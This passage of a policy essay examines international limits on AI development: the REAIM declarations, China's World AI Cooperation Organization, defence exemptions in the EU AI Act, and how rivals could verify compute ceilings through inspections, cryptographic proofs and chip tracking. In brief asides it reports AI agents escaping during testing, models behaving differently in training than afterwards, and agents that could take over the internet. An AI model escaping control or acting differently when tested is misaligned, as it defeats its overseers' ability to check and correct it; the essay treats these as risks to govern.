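The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) avoid the consensus problem because their declarations are not binding and states can decline to sign. Both the United States and China endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

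Other states were slower to sign as well. More than 50 countries backed the first declaration and more than 60 backed the second, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries in A Coruña signed at the summit. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 countries.

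The text's 20 principles were undemanding and included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. This differs from the effect of rivalry with China, because the hesitant governments seem to have worried about a quarrel with the United States, which protects them.

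### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. The members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony, but Caixin Global (2026) reports that the organisation operates outside the UN system.

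The World AI Cooperation Organisation's stated aims are cooperation, shared standards and wider access to AI. These matter to countries that have few chips and no frontier developer, and no American proposal offers them as much. But nothing in the published aims would slow China's own developers. A commentary summarised in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) presents the organisation as the open alternative to a US-led approach based on export controls. On that account, the organisation is partly a way for China to compete with the United States, which is unlikely to join a body whose supporters describe it that way.

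Membership is still a poor guide to which side a country has taken. Brazil, a founding member, also joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, a proposal on which China abstained. Pakistan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the A Coruña declaration.

### Exemptions for defence and national security

The two most developed legal texts on AI leave out the uses that governments consider most important to their security. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". In the same year, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature. The United States signed it under Biden. The convention provides that "matters relating to national defence do not fall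 within the scope of this Convention". Its parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law.

The EU AI Act exempts military systems only if they are used exclusively for military purposes. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the Act still covers the civilian product, but it doesn't cover a version the army commissions for its use alone. The Act also requires makers of the largest general-purpose models to take extra steps, such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents, but only if the model reaches the European market.

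The exemptions therefore leave a gap where the security framing is strongest. If a European government built a frontier model in a secret, Manhattan Project-style effort to keep up with its rivals, the AI Act would probably not apply, even though the project could create most of the dangers the Act is supposed to reduce. Neither text covers intelligence agencies' surveillance or offensive cyber operations either. The weapons talks in Geneva would not fill this gap, since they don't address how a government trains its models.

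The same reservation appears in weaker documents. The A Coruña declaration asks states to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", which leaves each state to judge how much to share. The General Assembly restricted the new scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI.

The AI race is not the only reason for these exemptions. They also follow a division of powers much older than the technology. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excluded national defence. The exemptions also made the texts easier to accept, just as leaving out underground tests made the Partial Test Ban possible. But with a general-purpose technology, a government can bring a project under an exemption by changing who pays for it and who uses it.

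### Two states, a small group or everyone

| | Two states | Small group | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | 2 | One per member, if the group needs unanimity | 128 in the CCW; none in the General Assembly, but its resolutions rarely bind states |
| Leading developers | Nearly all, if the two are the United States and China | Hardly any without those two | All, if those two join |
| Outsiders | Free to continue unless the two press them | May lose access to members' markets and supplies | Few, but they include the states that objected most |
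| Sensitive data | One recipient, which is the main rival | Easiest among allies | Hardest, because so many governments would see it |
| Legitimacy | Weakest | Depends on who belongs | Strongest |

Giving more states a veto can make agreement much less likely, even when each state is almost certain to accept. Suppose each state has a 99% chance of accepting a text and decides independently. Two states would both accept it 98% of the time, 22 states would all accept it 80% of the time, and 128 states would all accept it only 28% of the time.

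In practice a few states are much harder to persuade than the rest. If the United States and China each had only a 30% chance of accepting a limit, a deal between them would succeed 9% of the time. Adding 126 states that each had a 99% chance would reduce this to about 2.5%. Widening the talks makes agreement less likely, but most of the difficulty comes from persuading the United States and China.

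Similar arithmetic applies to leaks. If each government that received a confidential report had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 20% with 22 recipients and 72% with 128. An agreement between two rival states avoids this problem but has a worse one, because each state would be sharing the information with the rival it most wants to keep it from. Allies are in the best position to exchange details of a model's weaknesses. A universal body would have to rely on trusted inspectors or publish only summaries.

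Outsiders weaken a two-state deal by creating some of the danger themselves. In the two-state model, a limit removed the danger D completely if both states kept it. If developers elsewhere cause a share s of the danger whatever the two states do, the limit removes only the rest, and the danger needed for a one-off deal becomes

D > (g + kl) / [(1 − k)(1 − s)].

At k = 0.5 the threshold was 8. It rises to 10 if outsiders cause a fifth of the danger and to 16 if they cause half. The outsiders' share is probably small today, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. It will grow if others learn to build similar models more cheaply, so a deal that works with two members now may need many more members in a few years.

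### Starting with two and widening

The argument for starting with the United States and China is that no limit on the pace of AI can work without them, and that the two can settle the hardest terms more easily before other states join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of it in 1967, and almost every country eventually joined.

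The two powers could also use the UN Security Council, which can bind all states and gives only five members a veto. Once they agreed with each other, they would need to persuade Russia, Britain and France not to veto a resolution, and win enough votes from the ten other members. In 2004 the Council used its power to bind states in Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. A similar resolution on AI-designed pathogens would address a danger that both Washington and Beijing already recognise.

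Other countries may refuse rules they did not help write. France and China rejected the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as an attempt to preserve the existing powers' advantage, and China was still testing bombs in the atmosphere in 1980. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory, and now has nuclear weapons. A US-China ceiling on training compute could provoke the same reaction, particularly if the two countries kept their existing models and told others not to match them.

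The more immediate objection is that the first step may never happen. The United States and China have not yet agreed on any limit to the pace of AI development, and countries that wait for one may wait a long time.

### A coalition of middle powers

The Bennett School essay defines middle powers as all rich and middle-income countries except the United States and China. These countries have reason to act without waiting, since they are exposed to the same accidents and have no say in how the models are built. The signatories of the Call for Control already look like the start of a coalition.

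Such a coalition could have leverage. The EU can make access to its market depend on testing, and American developers already have to follow the AI Act to sell there. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If all the coalition's members required the same tests, a developer that refused them would lose many customers at once. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked this way, although CFC producers had substitutes to sell.

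The coalition would also need access to fewer secrets than a two-state deal would, because it could ask companies for evidence about particular products without asking either superpower to open its military projects. An incident-reporting system among 22 governments would give its members warnings they are not guaranteed to get through the US-China channel.

The main objection is that middle powers would be limiting other countries' developers. A government without a frontier model gives up little by calling for a ceiling, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would do if it were ahead. The votes on autonomous weapons give reason for caution, because several middle powers abstained once a limit affected a weapon they might need.

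The United States can also punish countries whose rules it dislikes. The Bennett School essay describes American control of key global infrastructure as a weapon against states that do not comply. It also mentions the visa ban on Thierry Breton, who oversaw the EU's rules for technology companies as a European commissioner. Most middle powers rely on American chips, models and cloud services, and many rely on American troops. A threat to withhold Dutch machines from American chip supply chains would be hard to believe while the Netherlands depends on the United States for its defence.

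Control over market access would also miss some dangers from models that have not been sold. A company can train a dangerous model and use it only in its own laboratories, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing. The coalition could refuse to buy from such a company, but it could not inspect the laboratories unless the company or its government agreed.

A middle-power coalition can still prepare texts and institutions that the two leading states might later want. If an AI accident made governments briefly open to international control, as the bombing of Hiroshima did, the United States and China would find it easier to adopt tested methods and join an existing reporting system than to create both during a crisis. Singapore's plan to begin with comparable tests and incident reports suits this purpose and needs neither superpower's permission.

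## Can compliance be checked between rivals?

Incident reports and safety test results are of little use to a rival that cannot tell whether they are true. Inspectors could check them, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the need for inspection is the main obstacle to limiting weapons, because access open enough to reassure one side may show it how to attack the other. Inspectors could also steal AI technology while checking it.

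### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that an arms control deal can work only if monitoring is likely enough to expose cheating and whatever else the monitors learn doesn't give their own side too large a military advantage. When no level of access meets both conditions, the states keep arming. They think the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by giving its rival enough access.

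In their formal model, one state can arm in secret while another watches it. If we leave out the discount for later payoffs, a deal can hold when

(p + t(1 − p))S ≥ pG − c.

Here p is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and t is the chance that monitoring exposes a failed attempt. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the other state gains if it succeeds in arming, and c is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the profit it can expect to make.

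More inspection can make a deal less likely, because access may also reveal where the inspected state is weak. This makes a conflict less damaging for the watching state, so the two states save less by avoiding one, and S falls. Suppose that p is 0.1, G is 50 and c is 1. If S is 10, the deal holds as long as monitoring exposes at least a third of failed attempts. If S falls to 5, monitoring has to expose 78% of them, and if S falls below 4, even certain detection is not enough.

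Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had nothing to hide but expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing weaknesses in its own forces. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help.

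Other scholars think domestic politics matters more, because governments have to satisfy hawks at home. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks are hard to satisfy because the inspections that would convince them are too dangerous to allow. This is plausible, although a government that wants more weapons can also use the risk of spying as an excuse to refuse inspections.

### What inspectors could learn about AI

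An inspection could expose at least three kinds of secrets held by a frontier developer. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The second is the developer's algorithms, which a rival could use to get more out of its own chips. The third is military work, since a data centre's records might show which intelligence agencies use it and when their activity rises.

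War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the data centre has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and for what. The answers would also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

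An analyst can learn a lot from even dull statistics by combining them with satellite images, electricity use and hiring records. A rival could also store the data and study it years later with better AI. *Proving the Negative* therefore concludes that better detection can make secrets harder to protect, because AI that spots a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from permitted ones. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already argued more generally that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier.

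*Proving the Negative* proposes "filterability" as the remedy, meaning that the inspected country should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. By the article's own account, it is still conjecture whether any system could guarantee this against a hostile intelligence service.

Shih and colleagues, who include American, Chinese and European researchers, examine how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. "This model is safe" is too vague for an inspector to check, but "this data centre trained no model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP this year" is specific enough. They divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Other researchers and companies have devised mechanisms of each kind.

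### Oversight

Oversight depends on people with the authority to ask questions. It suits claims about conduct, such as a company's claim that it tested a model for dangerous capabilities before using it. The company records what it trained and tested and reports this to a regulator. Inspectors compare the records with one another and with the equipment, question employees, and follow up any discrepancies. Employees who know the records are false can tell the inspectors under legal protection. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists such protection as one of the main mechanisms and warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

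AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the optimistic case that these simple methods together would make an unapproved training run very hard to hide. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. The inspector can count the machines and read the logs, but needs technical help to check whether the logs are accurate.

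Interviews and whistleblowers can fill part of this gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect both to be effective because they have a strong precedent and can test many kinds of claim. How well they work depends on how safe employees feel. If a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of exposure falls to 18%. American officials may therefore expect Chinese whistleblowers to be much rarer than American ones.

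China already has some of the legal powers needed to check compliance. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service. But China has no independent evaluator with an ongoing role inside a laboratory, which Amodei proposes for American companies. Even an evaluator like this would do little to reassure the rival government, which would have to trust a report by someone from the other country.

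Oversight could begin sooner than the other approaches because it uses familiar methods, but it also reveals the most. An evaluator with an employee's access may see the algorithms and possibly the weights. A company that accepts an evaluator from its own country could reasonably refuse one from a rival country.

### Proof

Cryptography lets one party convince another that it ran a particular calculation correctly on secret data, without showing the data. As Lawfare explains, two states could agree on a piece of code and each run it on its own private records. The rival would see only the result but could be certain that the agreed code had run on the right data.

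In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released a prototype called FlashProve, which proves that a specific model produced a specific answer. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights that it cannot later match to a different model. When the model answers a question, FlashProve creates a file that ties the answer to the commitment. Anyone with the file can run a verifier to check the claim without seeing the weights.

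The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models process, took up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 20 seconds. Making the proofs, however, took about 72 times as much chip time as answering the questions normally.

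Random checks could make the extra computing manageable. If a company had to prove one answer in every thousand, chosen at random after it had given them, the proofs would add about 7% to its computing. A company that secretly used a different model for 1% of a million answers would have about one chance in 23,000 of passing all 1,000 checks.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify rules on the pace of AI. The help would be only indirect, because FlashProve covers a model's answers, not its training. If proving training had the same overhead as proving inference, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two million days of chip time to prove. A state could also supply perfect proofs about one model while training another in a different building. The software also needs more checking, because Anthropic does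 not promise that the published design, its formal proof and the running code all match.

Another method is to repeat part of the work. The data centre keeps a record of its jobs, and a verifier reruns some of them and compares the results. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes the British firm Amodo Design using this technique to confirm that a data centre is running an approved model instead of training a new one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* presents verification as a way for both countries to slow down without naive trust, though the firm has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Scher and Thiergart list the method as an option, but the verifier would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak anything, which they call "a tall order".

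The general idea has support in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for records that show any tampering and for cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data.

### Infrastructure

Infrastructure-based methods check hardware, so they suit claims about where chips are and what they can physically do. Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because several data centres can train one model together and few factories make advanced chips.

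The simplest way to track chips requires no new technology. Each government declares its data centres, inspectors visit and count the chips, and cameras record any that are removed. Factories report each new chip so that inspectors can add it to their records. A more advanced method has each chip reply to signals from servers around the world. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This gives only a rough location, which protects secrets, but today's chips would need better security to prevent false replies.

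Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 400 billion parameters, one full exchange at two bytes per parameter is 800 gigabytes, while a thousand words of text take only a few kilobytes. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to anything else. The group can still answer users' questions, but it cannot efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and monitor the connection, but would not need to read any code.

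A more flexible option is to attach a secure processor to each chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the operator had declared, and control which other chips the chip connected to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips. According to Free Times, the start-up Lucid Computing is developing software that runs in a protected part of the chip and reports only whether the chip is running a specific model or training a new one.

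These designs reveal little, but both countries would have to trust the hardware. China has a recent reason for suspicion. Free Times reports that Nvidia was rebuked in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and switching them off remotely. *If you can't trust, then verify* considers mutually trusted chips unlikely because each country would worry that the other's spies had hidden something in them, and it treats physical inspections as more acceptable. The post describes an alternative called the Glass Perimeter, in which each country keeps its own chips and an optical splitter copies the signals passing through the cables between them.

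Plan A, a proposed US-China deal, would go much further. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a system in which factories, buyers and data centres would register their chips and submit to inspections. Eventually, either government could halt the chips in any data centre at any time. Critics have called the plan a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines through registration and inspections without becoming a surveillance state, and that chip prices might rise by a few per cent. This is a good answer to the worry about domestic surveillance, but it does less to address the risk that a rival could shut down any data centre during a war over something else.

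### Why a large training run is hard to hide

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 chip-days, which is 29 days on 1,000 chips or five years on 16.

A run a hundred times as large would occupy 100,000 chips for 29 days. An installation that size needs a great deal of power, cooling and networking equipment, which makes it visible to outsiders. A thousand chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and are easier to hide, since they would fit in an ordinary building. To find a run of that size, inspectors would have to know where the chips went after leaving the factory. They would also have to act quickly, because a 29-day run fits well within the single quarter that the two-state model allowed at k = 0.5.

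Inspectors can check a known data centre using what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator registers everything the chips do, and inspectors verify as much of the register as they can. If the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation, the operator has shown that it stayed within the limit.

This becomes difficult when the ceiling is low and the data centre is large. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 0.08% of them. To rule out such a run by accounting alone, inspectors would have to verify more than 99.9% of the work. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to verify about 92%. A stricter ceiling may reduce the danger more, but it is harder to verify this way.

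Slow connections between groups of chips could make compliance easier to check. A group of 128 chips that could not work with any others would need about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could check each group a few times a year without accounting for every hour, as long as the connections stayed slow between visits.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods in a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would plausibly lead to human extinction if companies built it before anyone knew how to control it. The treaty would therefore delay its development, possibly for decades, until people knew how to control it, while leaving existing AI in use.

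| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Chip time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Under 290 chip-days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 290 to 29,000 chip-days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Over 29,000 chip-days |

The upper threshold is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as much compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. The parties could change both thresholds later.

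Under the treaty, member countries would find their existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and keep large groups of them in monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare most small businesses and universities. That many chips would need about five years to reach the treaty's upper threshold for training compute, but only 18 days to reach the lower one. For smaller training runs, the treaty would therefore have to rely mainly on people asking for approval.

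Inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access to the monitored chips, and their first task would be to distinguish training from ordinary use. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant devices for the chips so it could allow more kinds of work with fewer inspections.

The draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the two countries would continue to verify compliance independently.

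If a country refused to join or broke the rules, members could restrict its supply of chips and chip-making equipment, impose sanctions and ban its officials from travelling. As a last resort they could disrupt its work on superintelligence. The treaty would therefore still depend partly on the threat of sabotage, which risks escalation. But unlike rivals without an agreement, members would have chip counts and inspection reports to consult before they acted.

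Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would end the American lead, expose some sensitive information and hurt industry and financial markets, but they think the danger justifies these drawbacks. They also admit that governments currently lack the political will to adopt the agreement.

### Objections to the draft

Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given capability, so a fixed ceiling becomes weaker over time. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds a year, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10²² after three years, and 16 chips could train it in 67 days. Scher and colleagues propose to slow this progress by restricting the research behind it, and to lower the thresholds if necessary. But research is harder to observe than chips. It can consist of a few people with a new idea, and questioning them about it would expose the kind of secret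 that makes states refuse inspections. Chip counts can probably support a ceiling for some years, but not indefinitely.

Companies and governments also own many advanced chips that no international body has ever counted. If there were ten million in the world and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could together complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues would search for hidden chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. They expect these methods to be effective in combination, because a missing chip leaves more than one trace. The supply of new chips would be easier to control, so the hidden stock would become older and less useful. But inspectors could never be sure they had found every chip, and governments would have to decide how much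 uncertainty to accept.

Military sites are the hardest places to inspect. A general might accept a foreign inspector in a commercial data centre but not in one that processes intelligence, and a treaty that exempted such sites would give countries an obvious place to cheat. The draft supports each country's own information gathering, which would include watching sites it cannot enter. Where inspectors can enter, they can check limits on connections without reading any code. The inspectors would still learn where the site was and how many chips it had, and Coe and Vaynman would expect some governments to find even that too dangerous.

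Scher and Thiergart concede that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed need years of research before anyone can use them, but they argue that access can often replace technology. For example, an inspector in the building can do much of what a secure chip would do from a distance. Inspections have to be more intrusive when the technology is less mature, so rivals that don't wait for it to mature face a worse trade-off between transparency and security.

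A crude alternative is to switch the machines off. In the review *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The shutdown would be extremely expensive, because the same chips also run the AI services that businesses already use. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen, which suggests that research on verification could make a treaty much cheaper, even if it isn't essential for a short emergency pause.

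Rivals can do some of this research before they agree on anything. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the new US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. The dialogue has no such measures yet, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published in War on the Rocks, describes it as a way to build confidence rather than arms control.

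### Which limits can states check now?

| Limit on | What states can check now | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Some visible effects, after the fact | What a military model will do, and whether a human really decides |
| Capabilities | Chips and connections at declared sites, if inspectors can enter | Hidden chips and better algorithms |
| Pace | A shutdown of declared data centres | Forbidden work at data centres that stay open |
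| Secrecy | Incidents that reach another country's networks | Accidents that stay inside a laboratory |

A ceiling on training compute is the easiest of these to check, because inspectors can count the hardware. The United States and China could begin to monitor a high ceiling with existing methods if they had physical access to declared data centres. They would be less sure of compliance with a low ceiling, and neither could completely rule out a secret site. Compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do.

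Limits on use are much harder to check. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts AI with the missiles of the INF Treaty, which inspectors could tell apart by their radiation. Inspectors cannot tell from a model's code and weights whether it will follow a launch order it was told to refuse. Some models have also behaved differently during training than afterwards, so a model that passes a test might still act differently in a war. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions therefore depends mostly on each country's interest in keeping it.

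Rivals can partly check each other's compliance with an incident-reporting rule. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network and the United States doesn't report it, China may discover the intrusion and know that the United States broke its promise. But nobody abroad would notice an agent that escaped within its developer's own systems, so evidence about such cases would have to come from employees or resident evaluators.

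A waiting period would be difficult to check unless it stopped nearly everything. If companies had to wait 90 days before training a new generation of models but could keep serving customers, inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use on the same chips. Slow connections would make this easier. Amodei's version, which restricts using a new model to improve later ones, would be even harder to check. Anyone who cannot read the questions put to the model may be unable to tell an engineer asking for help with research from a customer asking for help with software.

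## Could one country slow down first?

Many American politicians think that any limit China has not agreed to would give China the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium on AI development, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. This argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed. It is weaker if Chinese progress depends on following American work, because slowing American developers would then slow Chinese ones too.

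### How far behind is China?

Researchers usually compare Chinese and American models by finding how long ago an American model reached the Chinese model's test scores. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. It has also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. The UK AI Security Institute has compared Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Decoder reported on private tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. In December 2026, ChinaTalk used estimates like these to examine what would happen if the United States slowed down.

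| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Chinese and American models |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Open-weight and closed models |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models, on cyber tasks |
| CAISI, 2026 | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 |
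| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Chinese and American models |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | 13 to 14 months | The same, if Chinese firms could not follow American work closely |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models, tasks and periods. They also depend on release dates. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

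New models also arrive in jumps, so any estimate of the gap in months is unstable. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to beat that score, came out five months earlier. If Kimi had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it in August 2025, and the gap would have been more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi's score spans more than ten points.

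Some measures compare performance rather than estimating the gap in months. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. That figure comes from a ranking of users' preferences, and users may not notice a difference that matters on harder tasks.

All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's American level. That gap could be longer now that Chinese companies have less access to chips and American models. In late November, Tom's Hardware suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might grow to nine months.

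In his September essay, Amodei forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. He was not estimating how far behind Chinese models are. If he is right and Chinese models are seven months behind, agents built on them could do the same 13 to 19 months after he wrote.

### How much does China gain by following?

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. The developers train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. They also adopt techniques that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data months later at a much lower price.

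The estimate of 13 to 14 months comes mainly from IFP. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which, judging by past progress, should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that unauthorised distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months, though it had little evidence for calibrating this figure. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

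The alleged copying is large. Anthropic reported in February that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to LawAI. In September, Anthropic reported that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. China denies that its developers extract capabilities from American models, as Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) notes.

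The number of messages does not show how much the Chinese models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the operations Anthropic described in February "very mixed" and points out that most distillation is fairly harmless processing of existing data. Companies can also follow a leader without copying its answers. For example, according to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months despite limited public information.

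If American developers worked at half speed, Chinese developers who started 6.5 months behind and kept their full pace would catch up in 13 months. If the Chinese developers would be 13.5 months behind without copying, then copying could bring them close to the leader sooner, but they would need 27 months to overtake it.

The longer estimate assumes that copying cannot take a follower past the leader. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned his researchers from distilling other companies' models, partly because distillation would make it hard to surpass them. His ban also shows why the estimate may be too long, since a company with less to copy can put more effort into original research.

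### Restricting compute and automated research

In one of ChinaTalk's two scenarios, the United States restricts what developers can use, such as compute or AI that automates AI research. ChinaTalk expects the country to lose a large part of its lead as a result, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability requires several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up half its compute falls behind by less than one step.

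Suppose progress depended only on training compute, and that compute grew fivefold a year. It would then double every ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. A country that halved its compute once and then let it grow at the usual rate would stay about five months behind where it would otherwise have been.

IFP's figures imply a smaller loss. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each halving of compute shortens the lead by a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years in November 2025, so each halving would shorten the lead by 3.6 to 7.2 months. At the top of that range, halving compute would eliminate the whole lead visible from public releases.

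The illustration leaves out several things:

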